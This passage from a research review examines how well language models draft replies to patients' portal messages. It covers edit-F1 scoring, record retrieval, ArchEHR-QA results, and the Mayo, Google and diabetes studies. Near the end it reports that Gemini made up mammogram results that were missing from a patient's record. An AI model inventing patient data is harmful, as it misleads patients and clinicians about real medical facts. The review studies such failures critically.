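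Clinicians' replies usually left out the assessment and plan that models' replies usually included. A clinician who writes "Please come in so we can examine you" has decided that this patient should not be diagnosed by message. The care coordination rate also poses a problem for the models, because a reply saying that the clinic will be in touch after the results arrive commits the clinic to something nobody there has agreed to do.

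The study covered in NEPM's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) counted how often drafts contained assessments and plans, but nobody judged whether a particular diagnosis or treatment was unnecessary. The counts therefore don't show that AI "overdiagnoses and overtreats", as the headline also says, though the researchers raised that concern. The study's themes also don't separate general from patient-specific content, so "Your iron levels look normal" and "Low iron can cause tiredness" could both count as medical assessment.

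The labelling program also made errors. On 50 test sentences, it scored 0.67 for medical assessment and 0.71 for planning, where 1 is perfect. These errors probably don't explain a gap of 55 percentage points, though a long draft has more sentences that the program could mislabel.

### Real replies and paid replies

The clinicians' column in that table averages three quite different sets of replies. The first contains 300 replies that 196 clinicians actually sent through the portal. For the second, the researchers paid four primary care nurses to answer 300 real messages. For the third, they had a language model write 100 messages modelled on real ones, attached a summary of a real patient's record to each, and paid an experienced primary care doctor to reply.

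The paid clinicians saw a separate text box for each theme and a question asking what they would include if they had unlimited time.

| | Real replies | Paid nurses | Paid doctor, model-written messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's message, average words | 69 | 83 | 110 |
| Reply, average words | 55 | 53 | 70 |
| Symptom questions | 5% | 23% | 79% |
| Medication questions | 2% | 9% | 79% |
| Medical assessment | 38% | 31% | 33% |
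| Medical planning | 27% | 24% | 5% |
| Contingency planning | 3% | 7% | 56% |

Clinicians' replies contained symptom questions 36% of the time, but that figure comes largely from one doctor's answers to 100 simulated messages. Only 5% of the replies that patients actually received contained such a question, close to the small models' 2%. The difference in assessment and planning is more reliable, because clinicians included each much less often than the models in all three sets.

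The nurses, whom the researchers had asked for ideal replies, averaged 53 words, against 55 for clinicians' real replies, even though the nurses were answering longer messages. They asked more questions than clinicians did in practice but didn't explain more. This suggests that giving nurses more time would not, by itself, make them write like chatbots.

Two things limit how much the match shows. The researchers paid the nurses $50 for every ten replies, so the nurses had no financial reason to write long ones. Some real replies also contained standard text that clinicians insert with a shortcut, such as a list of symptoms and a hotline number. This text raises the average, so the typical real reply was probably shorter than 55 words.

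### How edit-F1 works

The sentence-by-sentence matching that Seegmiller and colleagues use produces a score called edit-F1, an estimate of how much a clinician would have to change a draft. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Split the clinician's reply into sentences.
2. For each sentence, have a judge model look for text in the draft that the clinician would not need to rewrite. If it finds some, count a match. If it doesn't, count an addition, because the clinician would have to write that sentence.
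3. Remove the matching text from the draft and count the sentences left over. These are deletions.
4. Calculate recall (the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covers), precision (the share of the draft that matches the reply) and their harmonic mean, which is the edit-F1.

The nurse's reply to the tired man has five sentences. Suppose a model's draft has 12, and two of them match the nurse's, saying that tiredness is common after radiotherapy and that walking helps. The nurse would then have to add three sentences and delete ten.

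- Recall is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40.
- Precision is 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17.
- Edit-F1 is (2 × 2) ÷ (2 × 2 + 3 + 10) = 4 ÷ 17, or about 0.24.

The researchers interpret an edit-F1 of 0.24 as a 24% reduction in editing, measured against a draft of the same length with no matching sentences. With that draft, the nurse would have deleted 12 sentences and written five, making 17 edits. With two matches she makes 13, a saving of 4 in 17. Compared with starting from an empty page, she writes three sentences instead of five but also has ten to read and delete. Whether that saves time depends on how quickly she can see that those ten should be deleted.

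The judge model was a version of Llama that the researchers trained on 450 examples. On 50 further examples, it agreed with their own matching decisions 96% of the time. The matching takes some account of specific content. In one example, the clinician had asked the patient to report any problems getting the medicine, and the draft invited "questions or concerns". The researchers counted this as no match because the draft was too vague. However, every sentence carries the same weight, so omitting a thank-you lowers a draft's score as much as omitting a low blood count.

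### A model's draft and another clinician's draft

Seegmiller and colleagues tested three larger models from 2025 (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS) on the 100 model-written messages, which contained no private information. Each model received either the plain instruction or one that also described the eight themes and advised it to be concise.

The comparison between clinicians uses the 40 messages that three of them, the doctor and two nurses, all answered. Each clinician's reply to a message served as a draft for the other two clinicians.

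| Source of the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, plain instruction (average) | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS, plain instruction | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain instruction | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, plain instruction | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the themes | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

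The best commercial model's draft matched a clinician's reply about as closely as another clinician's reply did, which complicates the claim that models miss what clinicians include. On average, one clinician's reply covered only a quarter of what another had written, while Gemini's draft covered 43%.

Gemini's recall is probably higher partly because its drafts were longer than the clinicians' replies. Dividing recall by precision gives a rough estimate of the drafts' length relative to the replies. (In the worked example, 0.40 ÷ 0.17 is about 2.4, which matches the draft's 12 sentences to the nurse's five.) By this estimate, Gemini's drafts were about twice as long as the clinicians' replies, and GPT-OSS's were about seven times as long. A clinician who wrote twice as much would presumably also cover more of a colleague's reply.

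The difference between 0.26 and 0.24 is too small to show that Gemini did better than the clinicians. The clinicians' figure comes from only three people and 40 messages, while Gemini's comes from all 100. Gemini's instructions also listed the themes that headed the clinicians' text boxes. This may have made its drafts more similar to the clinicians' replies than they would have been to messages typed in a busy clinic. Still, Claude reached 0.25 without being given the themes.

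The researchers also scored whether drafts contained the same themes as the doctor's replies, regardless of the exact content. Judging by these scores, the large models probably offered an assessment almost every time, as the small models did, though the researchers don't report how often. The doctor included an assessment in 33 of 100 replies. A model that included one in every draft would have 33 matches and 67 surplus assessments, for a score of 66 ÷ 133, or 0.50. All three large models scored 0.50 with either set of instructions.

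### Reports that editing takes longer than writing

In the Dartmouth study, a program compared finished texts and estimated the changes. Nobody edited a draft or timed anything, so the study didn't measure whether editing takes longer than writing. Some coverage still presented it as a study of clinicians' time, including ICT&health's *When AI creates more work than it saves* (2026), which reports that correcting AI-written text often takes doctors more time than writing it themselves.

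Dartmouth's release probably encouraged the misunderstanding. It reports that physicians "may spend more time editing" than writing, and mentions only near the end that future work will examine how long editing takes. It also describes a portal that already used AI to draft replies, but according to the paper, the health system did not allow the researchers' models to be used for live messages.

Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) is more careful and notes that the release contained no measurements of clinicians' time. But it credits a 26% reduction in editing to TADPOLE, the researchers' method for training models on pairs of better and worse replies. The 26% comes from the edit-F1 score of 0.26 for Gemini, which was not trained with TADPOLE. The best small model trained with TADPOLE scored 0.25. Both scores also use the useless draft as their baseline.

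The release's claim that adapting the models improved accuracy by 33% also needs careful reading, because it refers to a relative rise in edit-F1, from 0.10 to 0.14 on the nurses' replies and from 0.16 to 0.20 on the doctor's. Most of the content in an adapted draft still had no match in the clinician's reply.

Timothy Burdick, a family physician and one of the researchers, told Dartmouth he guessed that clinicians would see a substantial benefit only if they had to edit less than 30% of a draft's content, and that editing 75% of a message might take more effort than writing it from scratch. These are his impressions, and measurements from working clinics are a better guide to how drafts affect clinicians' time.

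### Is missing nuance partly disagreement?

Two clinicians can answer the same message very differently, so some of what a model's reply seems to lack may be what one clinician happened to include. In an example from the Dartmouth paper, a patient with seasonal allergies asked whether to try something stronger or come in for an appointment. One clinician expressed sympathy and asked which medicines the patient had tried and what had helped before. Another asked six questions, including about fever and shortness of breath, told the patient to call for an appointment, and added that the triage nurses could help if things got worse.

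By a rough count, the short reply covers one of the long reply's eight sentences, and it would score 0.20 as a draft for the long reply. If a study used the long reply as its reference, the short one would be rated badly incomplete, although an experienced clinician wrote it.

The three clinicians agreed more about broad aims than about wording or content. All three asked about symptoms in reply to 53% of the 40 messages. None of them offered a treatment plan for 93% of the messages, which the researchers take as reluctance to treat patients through the portal. They disagreed most often about whether to ask about medicines. All three did so for 20% of the messages, and only one or two did for the rest. They also disagreed about whether to include contingency plans, such as when to go to an emergency department. No message received one from all three, and about half received one from only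 one or two. Clinicians told the researchers that they differ on these plans because some think such warnings burden patients more than they help.

When a model leaves out a warning that a particular clinician gave, the omission may reflect a difference in professional opinion. A model that warns every patient will match the clinicians who like to give warnings but annoy those who don't. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt models to individual clinicians. This would probably raise the scores, but it would also teach a model the clinician's omissions along with their good habits.

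Disagreement between clinicians can't explain everything, though, and this experiment was poorly suited to showing what else matters. A language model wrote the messages, and the clinicians had never met the patients and had no earlier conversations, notes or test results to draw on. Their replies, like the models', therefore lacked most of the patient-specific detail that a nurse might add in practice. The experiment measures how much clinicians differ when they answer strangers, which doesn't tell us how closely two nurses who both knew the tired man would agree about him.

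Another comparison in the study comes closer to answering that question. The paid nurses saw the same message and record summary as the models. The clinicians who sent the real replies could open the whole record, and some presumably knew the patient. If this extra knowledge gave the real replies much content that a model could not produce, the models' drafts should have matched the real replies less well than they matched the nurses' replies. But the unadapted small models scored 0.10 on both sets. After training on the 144,000 past conversations, they scored 0.14 on the nurses' replies and 0.15 on the real ones.

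Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that real replies are harder to match partly because they draw on knowledge scattered through the record system, which the model can't access. Scores on real replies are lower than those on the model-written messages, but no lower than those on the paid nurses' replies. Knowledge of the patient may account for only a small share of the sentences in a typical reply, or edit-F1 may be too crude to detect it. The two sets also contained different messages, and the scores were already so low that they had little room to fall. A sentence about a blood count may matter a great deal to the patient but has little effect on an average over hundreds of replies.

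Drafts might also reduce the disagreement between physicians. Hu and colleagues report that, in the experiment with invented messages from cancer patients, physicians wrote replies that were more consistent with one another when they worked from GPT-4's drafts. This is an improvement if the physicians had differed only by habit, but if they had differed because each noticed something about the patient, the shared draft may have led them to leave it out.

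Disagreement among clinicians probably explains much of the missing detail about decisions, since competent clinicians often choose different questions, tests and warnings. It explains much less of the missing detail about facts. Two nurses could reasonably disagree about whether to mention the tired man's blood count, but not about what it was. And if the lab doesn't draw blood on Thursdays, any reply that sends him there on a Thursday is wrong.

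## What changes when the model is given the patient's data

A model can mention the tired man's blood count only if the clinic's software sends it with his message. In experiments so far, answers have generally improved when models received more of the patient record. But models fail to use some facts they receive, and some of what a nurse knows was never in the record.

### How a blood count gets from the record into a reply

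The clinic or its software vendor decides in advance which parts of the patient's record the model may use. When the patient sends a message, the software searches those parts for relevant material, a step called retrieval. It then puts that material, the message and the instructions into the prompt, the text the model reads before writing the reply.

| Step | How the man's blood count can get lost |
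|---|---|
| Selection | The clinic passes on medicines and appointments but not test results |
| Retrieval | The search finds notes about radiotherapy but not the laboratory's entry |
| Insertion in the prompt | The record exceeds the length limit, and the software cuts the part with the count |
| Writing | The model has the count but leaves it out, or treats an old count as the latest |

A common search method converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the patient's message in the same way and retrieves the closest passages. The man wrote that he was "wiped out by lunchtime", while the laboratory's entry might read "Hb 11.8 g/dL". A nurse would connect the two, but they share no words and the search may not link them. The Mayo Clinic's systems instead use a language model to read the message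 and select what to look up. That works here if the model identifies anaemia as a possible cause of tiredness and requests the latest blood count.

A patient can't tell from a reply why it leaves out a relevant fact, such as their blood count, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the software did not supply the fact, the clinic can give the model wider access to the record. If the model received the fact and did not use it, wider access won't help, and the extra text may make the fact easier to overlook. If nobody recorded the fact, the model can get it only from the patient or the staff. To distinguish these failures, researchers need to know what was in the record and the prompt, as well as how the replies scored.

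Putting the whole record in the prompt avoids losing facts in retrieval. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, did this with the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. They used 1,664 questions with known answers to test models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% correctly. Its accuracy was 96.4% on the shortest quarter of the records and 93.8% on the longest. Clinical review found clinically significant errors in 2.9% of its answers.

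Other results were less reassuring. Accuracy on whether a patient had received treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% depending on the system. Llama-Poro-2-70B, a model adapted to Finnish, scored 92.6% on the shortest records and 6.2% on the longest, which were too long for it to take in whole. In about 1% of cases, the best model answered a question correctly but made a clinically significant error when the same question was worded differently.

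The questions in that study were ones a clinician would ask, such as what percentage of a tumour's cells had a certain receptor, so each question specified the fact to find. The tired man does not ask about his haemoglobin, so a model answering him has to work out which facts matter before it can find them. For portal messages, 95% is therefore probably too high an estimate.

### One model, three amounts of data

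Most comparisons change the model and the data together, but Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only the data in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*. The researchers, who work at Google, tested the company's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They collected 2,257 health questions, some from web searches, some modelled on chatbot conversations and some that patients had asked their care teams. They paired each question with a real, de-identified record that plausibly fitted it.

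Gemini answered each question with no patient record, with a basic summary of demographics, conditions and medicines, and with full clinical notes, which averaged more than 10,000 words. Clinicians who could see the full record rated the answers to 95 of the questions. A language model also rated the answers. Scores ran from −1 to 1.

| | No record | Basic summary | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
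| Helpfulness, clinicians | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Clear next steps, clinicians | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Helpfulness, language model as judge (same subset) | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

This is the clearest evidence that data alone can improve an answer. It also suggests that a short list of conditions and medicines provides most of the benefit, because clinicians found answers based on the full notes no more helpful than those based on the summary. The language model, however, rated the full-notes answers higher. Even if a summary is enough on average, it can leave out something that matters to one patient. A basic summary would include the tired man's hormone injections but not his blood count.

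One example question was what tachycardia (a fast heart rate) means. The matching record showed a woman with persistent tachycardia, weight loss and chronic fatigue. Without the record, Gemini explained the term and listed possible causes. With it, Gemini noted that her fast heart rate was persistent and might help explain her other symptoms.

The clinicians' ratings of personalisation, accuracy and safety did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. The personalisation result is odd, because the same clinicians often complained in their written comments that answers without the record were generic. The researchers point out that several of these ratings were already high without the record, which left little room for improvement. With a subset of 95, the comparison could also have missed a modest difference.

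The language model flagged mistakes about the timing of events in 5.7% of answers based on full notes, compared with 2.8% of those based on the summary. When one user asked about a culture taken in November, Gemini attributed it to an abscess and a course of antibiotics from August. When another asked how to care for a skin biopsy, Gemini interpreted the question as referring to a biopsy from three years earlier, although the record showed later visits.

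Gemini also overlooked facts it had been given. When a user asked about the signs of syphilis, it failed to mention a possible exposure recorded in an earlier year. In another answer, it correctly cited a patient's history of blood clots and use of a combined contraceptive pill as reasons to see a doctor about possible bronchitis. The clinicians were more worried that someone with a history of clots was taking that pill at all, a concern Gemini did not raise. A rater who checked only whether the answer mentioned facts from the record would have given it full marks.

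Data about the patient can also narrow an answer too much. When asked how to treat skin redness, Gemini's answer covered only causes suggested by the patient's recorded conditions. A clinician judged the answer potentially harmful because it left out other causes and did not tell the patient to see a doctor for a diagnosis.

No clinicians wrote answers for this study, so it can't show how much giving a model the patient's record reduces the difference between the model's answers and a care team's. The questions and records also came from different people.

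### Whether models use the sentences that matter

The ArchEHR-QA contests test more directly whether a model uses the patient data it receives. Soni and Demner-Fushman built the test cases at the US National Library of Medicine and describe them in *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* (2025). They took questions about hospital stays from a public forum about health and matched each one with a discharge summary from a different, real patient with a similar story. Where necessary, they changed small details in the question, such as "mother" to "father".

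Annotators, including licensed clinicians, then labelled every sentence in an excerpt from the summary as essential to the answer, supplementary or not relevant. Clinicians also wrote a reference answer of about 75 words. Excerpts averaged 26 sentences, about seven of which were essential.

In one case, a relative asked whether an 88-year-old woman who had hit her head really needed the antibiotics she received in hospital. The excerpt had eight sentences, two of them essential, and recorded that her oxygen was low, that an X-ray showed she was developing pneumonia, and that she improved after staff started antibiotics. One system answered that there was "no information available regarding the necessity of these medications". Because the excerpt was so short, this is a clear example of a model failing to use a fact it had been given.

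Systems must cite the sentences they rely on. Recall is the share of essential sentences that the answer cites, precision is the share of cited sentences that are essential, and the main score, F1, combines the two.

Twenty-nine teams submitted 75 systems to the 2025 ArchEHR-QA contest, according to *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025). *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes the 2026 contest, which had 167 cases and scored the stages of the work separately. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) lists the results, including its team's first place for finding evidence.

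| Contest and task | Best score out of 100 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: cite the essential sentences in an answer | 58.8 | 49.6 | 72.0 |
| 2026: pick out the essential sentences | 63.7 | 60.2 | 67.6 |
| 2026: match a clinician's finished answer to the sentences behind it | 81.5 | 88.0 | 75.9 |
| 2026: write the answer | 36.3 (similarity to the clinician's answer) | – | – |

The best system for finding evidence in 2026 still missed about a third of the sentences that clinicians considered essential. Systems did much better at tracing a finished answer back to the record. Language models judging completeness had a similar weakness: they could check whether a given item was present but were poor at deciding which items a patient needed. (The two years used different test cases and tasks, so the rise from 58.8 to 63.7 may not be progress.)

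Retrieval can make this worse. In Soni and Demner-Fushman's first tests, Llama 4 cited 48% of the essential sentences when it wrote an answer from the whole excerpt and then added citations. The share fell to 33% when a filter first selected sentences whose embeddings resembled the question's. Filtering need not lower the share this much. Of the 24 teams that described their systems in 2025, 20, including the winner, selected evidence before writing, often with more careful methods.

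The labels are also open to dispute. Clinicians reviewing the first version agreed with 77% of them, and their most common change was to downgrade sentences they considered less than essential. The organisers have not reported how a second clinician would score on the task, so it's hard to know how far below human performance a score of 63.7 is.

In *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) had three medical students judge each of 2,800 answers from 28 systems. By majority vote, 88.3% of the answers used evidence from the patient's record, but only 45.9% fully answered the question. Another 27.4% partly answered it, and 20.7% did not answer it.

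Most of these answers contained something specific to the patient, but fewer than half were complete. The Mayo Clinic found the opposite for prostate cancer messages, where the model's replies were nearly as complete as the care team's but lacked patient-specific detail. The difference is partly due to the tests, which counted an answer as using evidence if the record supported a single statement in it. That standard was easy to meet, particularly because the systems were instructed to cite the record.

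Copying from the record does not make an answer useful. One team, DMIS Lab, ranked first in 2025 when the organisers compared answers with the patient's question and the essential sentences, but the same answers ranked last of 24 for similarity to the clinicians' answers. In the medical students' judgements, systems whose wording stayed closest to the record also tended to rank lower on whether they answered the question, by two of the measures used.

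ArchEHR-QA is a limited test of record access. People chose each discharge summary because it could be used to answer the question, then cut the irrelevant paragraphs. The contests therefore test how models handle a short text that contains the relevant information, but not whether software can find that text among years of notes, test results and letters.

### Epic's drafts against systems with wider access

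The main comparison using real portal messages comes from the Mayo Clinic's radiation oncology department. Cao and colleagues compared drafts from Epic's tool with replies from two systems that the clinic runs. In both clinic systems, Gemini 2.5 Flash selected the data to fetch from the patient record and the radiotherapy database. GPT-4.1 then wrote the replies in one system and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the other. Epic's tool used Epic's instructions and a selection of information about the patient.

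Six clinicians (a physician, three residents or fellows, an advanced practice provider and a nurse) rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written each reply. They could open the patients' records.

| | Epic's tool | GPT-4.1 with wider access | Gemini 2.5 Pro with wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, out of 5 | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.39 |
| Editing needed, from 1 (none) to 4 (major) | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
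| Change in completeness for each extra point of difficulty | −0.26 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The clinicians judged that about 70% of the replies from the wider-access systems needed no editing, compared with about 28% of Epic's drafts. The gap was largest in completeness and empathy, and smaller in correctness.

The last row of the table shows how completeness changed with the difficulty of answering a message, which the clinicians rated from 1 to 5. From the easiest messages to the hardest, the completeness of Epic's drafts fell by about one point, while that of the other replies hardly changed. This would make sense if harder questions depend more on information in the record and Epic's tool did not have it.

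A weaker model or more cautious instructions in Epic's tool could also explain this result. The systems differed in their models, searches, prompts and data, and Cao and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of any one difference. Their prompts placed fewer restrictions on the reply than Epic's did. They had also tested models and prompts on 24 earlier messages from the same department, whereas Epic's tool has to serve many kinds of clinic.

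GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same when they used the same search method. Reviewers commented that Epic's drafts often acknowledged the patient's concern and offered reassurance without answering the question. Missing data could explain this, but Cao and colleagues suggest that the tool may also avoid answers it can't support.

The Ohio State drafts, which came from an older version of Epic's tool, had the same weakness as those at the Mayo Clinic. Their most common fault was failing to answer the patient's question. Comparisons that rely on such drafts therefore probably underestimate what a model could write with more of the patient's record.

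Wider access did not prevent every patient-specific error. In one prostate cancer case, all three systems recommended repeating the PSA test every six months. PSA, or prostate-specific antigen, is a blood protein that doctors measure to check whether the cancer is active. Six months can be a reasonable interval, but it was wrong for this man. Cao and colleagues don't report whether his record contained the right schedule. If it did, the two systems with wider access failed to retrieve it or failed to use it. If his physician had not written it down, they could not have found it.

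Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score but also made errors that looked like patient-specific detail. One reply included medication information that was not in the patient's chart, and another included an instruction to fast before a PSA test. A clinician who trusts a reply because it sounds well informed could miss such errors.

The study shows that the clinic's own systems did better than Epic's tool on these messages. It doesn't show whether they matched the nurses and physicians who had answered the messages, because the raters did not score the care team's replies. Comparing these scores with the care team's scores in the earlier Mayo study wouldn't show this either, because the two studies used different messages, raters and scales.

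### When clinicians and the model get the same case

The strongest evidence that models can include patient-specific detail in their answers comes from diabetes care. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.1 and senior UK diabetes clinicians the same information about 12 cases. Each case combined a real recording from a continuous glucose monitor (a sensor that measures glucose throughout the day) with an invented description of the patient's treatment, diet, activity and main worries.

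Six clinicians took two cases each and answered 12 questions per case, as they would when writing to a patient. GPT-5.1 answered the same 144 questions. Its prompt contained the patient's description, a summary of the glucose readings and graphs of them, so the model did not have to search for the patient's data. The software retrieved only reference material, mainly guidelines and patient education, and added two short passages of it to each prompt.

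Three clinicians then rated each answer without being told its source, and nobody rated their own.

| Mean score out of 5 | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.37 | 3.58 |
| Personalisation | 4.25 | 3.38 |
| Clinical accuracy | 4.40 | 3.84 |
| Empathy | 4.37 | 3.30 |
| Average length in words | 211 | 73 |

The researchers defined personalisation as the explicit use of details from the case rather than generic advice, which is close to patient-specific detail. The model led on personalisation by almost 0.9 points. Its overall lead was largest on questions about interpreting glucose readings (1.01 points) and smallest on questions about long-term goals and motivation (0.42).

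Length may account for part of the personalisation gap. The researchers had suggested 150 to 250 words, but the clinicians averaged 73, which left less room for details of the case. A statistical analysis found that word count did not explain the difference in overall quality, but most of the clinicians wrote far less than the model, so the analysis had few answers of similar length to compare. Blinding was also weak, because raters identified the source correctly in 80.7% of ratings. The raters agreed only modestly about personalisation, with an intraclass correlation of 0.22 for a single rater.

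A larger limitation is that the researchers had already written down everything anyone could know about these patients. A clinician who has treated someone for ten years may remember that he skips lunch when he is busy, or that he has tried a low-carbohydrate diet twice and hated it. The clinicians in this study had never met the patients, had no earlier messages to read and could not phone them. The researchers also told the model to avoid individual treatment decisions, such as changing a dose. The study therefore tests the use of recorded facts, but provides little evidence about treatment decisions or the use of knowledge from earlier contact.

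Raters' safety comments provide limited evidence that the model did less well on local arrangements. Raters could add a comment when they had a safety concern, and 23 of these comments remain. Fifteen were about whether a patient was eligible for GLP-1 drugs, a group of diabetes and weight-loss medicines, under the National Health Service's body mass index criteria. Thirteen of those 15 concerned the model's answers. Because the comments were optional, they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Raters recorded major safety concerns in three of 432 ratings each for the model and the clinicians.

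When a current model and a specialist have the same written facts, the model can use them at least as visibly as the specialist does. Some of the generic replies in earlier studies therefore probably resulted from what the software supplied to the model. A model may not do as well with a real record, where the important fact could be one line among 10,000 words and nobody has prepared a summary.

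A small Mayo Clinic study with real patients gave a more mixed result. Fifteen patients tried MedEduChat, a chatbot that uses the patient's record to teach them about prostate cancer. Clinicians who read the conversations scored it 2.7 out of 3 for completeness and 2.3 for personalisation. The higher score for completeness matches the usual finding that models' answers are more complete than specific. It is only weak support for that finding, because the study had few patients and no clinicians' answers for comparison, and the two scales may not be equally strict.

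### Chatbots that patients connect to their own records

Patients in the United States can connect their own records to ChatGPT. In the first test version, users had to open a separate health area to get the full benefit, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). More than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside that area. In those conversations, a patient could have connected his blood count and still received an answer that didn't take it into account.

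The version that OpenAI launched in July 2026 can use connected data in any conversation, but by default it asks permission first. If the tired man refuses, the chatbot has only what he types and what it may remember from earlier chats. OpenAI also warns that connected data may be incomplete or out of date. For example, the medicines list may still include a drug the patient has stopped taking. Users can therefore correct the list and add missing details such as family history. One of the Mayo patients had stopped taking tamsulosin before cataract surgery. A chatbot relying on an outdated list might have told him to keep taking it, although his message would have corrected the mistake.

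Few independent tests have used connected records. In January 2026, a Washington Post reporter gave ChatGPT ten years of Apple Watch data (MacRumors, *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report*, 2026). The reporter asked for a heart health grade, then connected medical records and asked again, but the grade rose only to a D (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

ChatGPT now had the reporter's weight, blood pressure and cholesterol, but it still relied heavily on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. Independent researchers have found that these estimates can run low, by 13% on average. The analysis appalled the cardiologist Eric Topol. This was one person's test of an unusual request, but it shows that a chatbot can have more reliable data and still give too much weight to a less reliable estimate.

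A more systematic study tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written clinical scenarios. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* reports that ChatGPT Health missed about 52% of the cases that physicians had classed as emergencies. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* quotes Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who was not involved, as saying that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional". The result matters for anyone deciding whether to go to hospital, but written scenarios don't show whether a chatbot can find and use the right fact in a real person's record.

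OpenAI says physicians tested the product extensively with connected data before its release, but its announcement gives no results from those tests. The closest substitute is the Google experiment, which suggests that connecting even a list of conditions and medicines should make answers more helpful, and that users with long records should check the dates of anything the chatbot mentions.

### Facts that nobody recorded

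Suppose the tired man had told the nurse on the phone that he no longer goes for walks because his knee hurts, but she had noted only that he was getting up at night. She would know not to recommend walking. A model given his complete record would probably recommend it, as most general advice on fatigue does, because the record would not mention his knee.

Researchers have learned little about how often models lack information they need to answer a patient's question, because they usually remove such cases before testing. Cao and colleagues excluded messages that depended on earlier communication or attachments the models could not see. The ArchEHR-QA organisers picked discharge summaries that contained the information needed to answer the question. In the diabetes study, there was no information about the patient beyond the written case.

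These choices make sense for testing how a model uses information, but they remove the messages on which a nurse who knows the patient has the greatest advantage. A study that kept those messages would have to ask the people who wrote the original replies whether each detail came from the record, a conversation, or a decision they made while writing, and none of these studies did.

A model that lacks a fact may invent it instead of leaving it out. In the Google experiment, one user asked about mammogram results that were not in the record. Gemini recognised that the results were missing when it had the full notes, but made some up when it had only the basic summary. Nothing in the summary showed whether the results did not exist or the software had not passed them on. Clinics that supply only part of the record could reduce this risk by stating in the prompt what they have left out.

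## Whether models ask patients for missing facts

A model can ask the patient for a missing fact instead of guessing at it. Some facts are known only to the patient, such as how he slept last night, whether he finished the tablets, or what he meant by a vague word.

### Two replies to a vague message

Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-up Question Generation For Enhanced Patient-Provider Conversations*, give the example of a 55-year-old man with lung cancer. He writes that he has felt "off" for a few days and is losing his hair quickly, and asks whether he can do anything. His record lists diabetes, a chemotherapy drug and oxycodone, a strong painkiller. A general reply, invented here, might run:

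> I'm sorry you're feeling unwell. Hair loss is common during chemotherapy, and hair usually grows back afterwards. Feeling off can come from tiredness, dehydration, low blood counts, an infection or your pain medicine. Rest when you can, drink plenty of fluids and eat small meals. Call us straight away if you have a fever or trouble breathing.

The clinician in the example replies more like this:

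> Hair loss is normal with your treatment. What do you mean by "off"? Any fever, headaches or diarrhoea?

The general reply lists five possible causes and leaves the man to work out which applies to him. The clinician's questions could narrow them down in one exchange. Fever matters most, because during chemotherapy it can be the first sign of a dangerous infection, and his record can't show whether he has a fever this morning. The general reply also warns him about fever, which protects him if he reads to the end and takes his temperature.

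A rater who sees only these two texts could easily score the general reply higher for completeness. It answers the man's question, and a checklist written for his message would probably include rest, fluids and when to call. The clinician's reply has none of these. Its benefit comes in the next message, after the man has answered, and most comparisons stop before then. The Mayo Clinic study, for example, included only exchanges of one message and one reply, which probably excluded many conversations in which staff had asked something and the patient had written back.

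Raters don't always mark a reply down for asking a question. The Mayo graders gave full marks for completeness to the care-team reply that asked a man whether he was emptying his bladder. Some HealthBench conversations also test whether a model seeks missing context.

### Getting a model to write the questions

Models that are simply told to reply seldom include questions. When Seegmiller and colleagues tested small models this way, 2% of the drafts included questions about symptoms. Other researchers have therefore given a model only the task of writing questions.

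*Using large language model to guide patients to create efficient and comprehensive clinical care message* (Liu, Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at Vanderbilt University Medical Center to have language models write follow-up questions for patients. *Using Large Language Models to Improve Patient-Provider Communications*, a conference poster that appears to report the same work, says that patients' messages often lack important details, so clinicians have to write back several times. Five physicians rated the usefulness, completeness, conciseness and clarity of questions from care teams, ChatGPT and a model with additional training. The researchers concluded that both models could write more useful and complete questions than the care teams had. But according to Gatto and colleagues, the study used only seven synthetic messages and no patient records. Seven messages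 are too few to support a general claim, and without records nobody could tell whether a question was unnecessary.

Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth built a much larger test. They collected 150 real portal messages about symptoms, along with the 514 follow-up questions that clinicians had sent in reply. They also had nine physicians, nurses and residents write 2,336 questions for 250 messages that a model had written to go with real, de-identified records. The clinicians asked an average of 3.4 questions per real message and 9.3 per model-written one. The researchers suggest that clinicians ask more when they have time to think, or when they know they are being studied.

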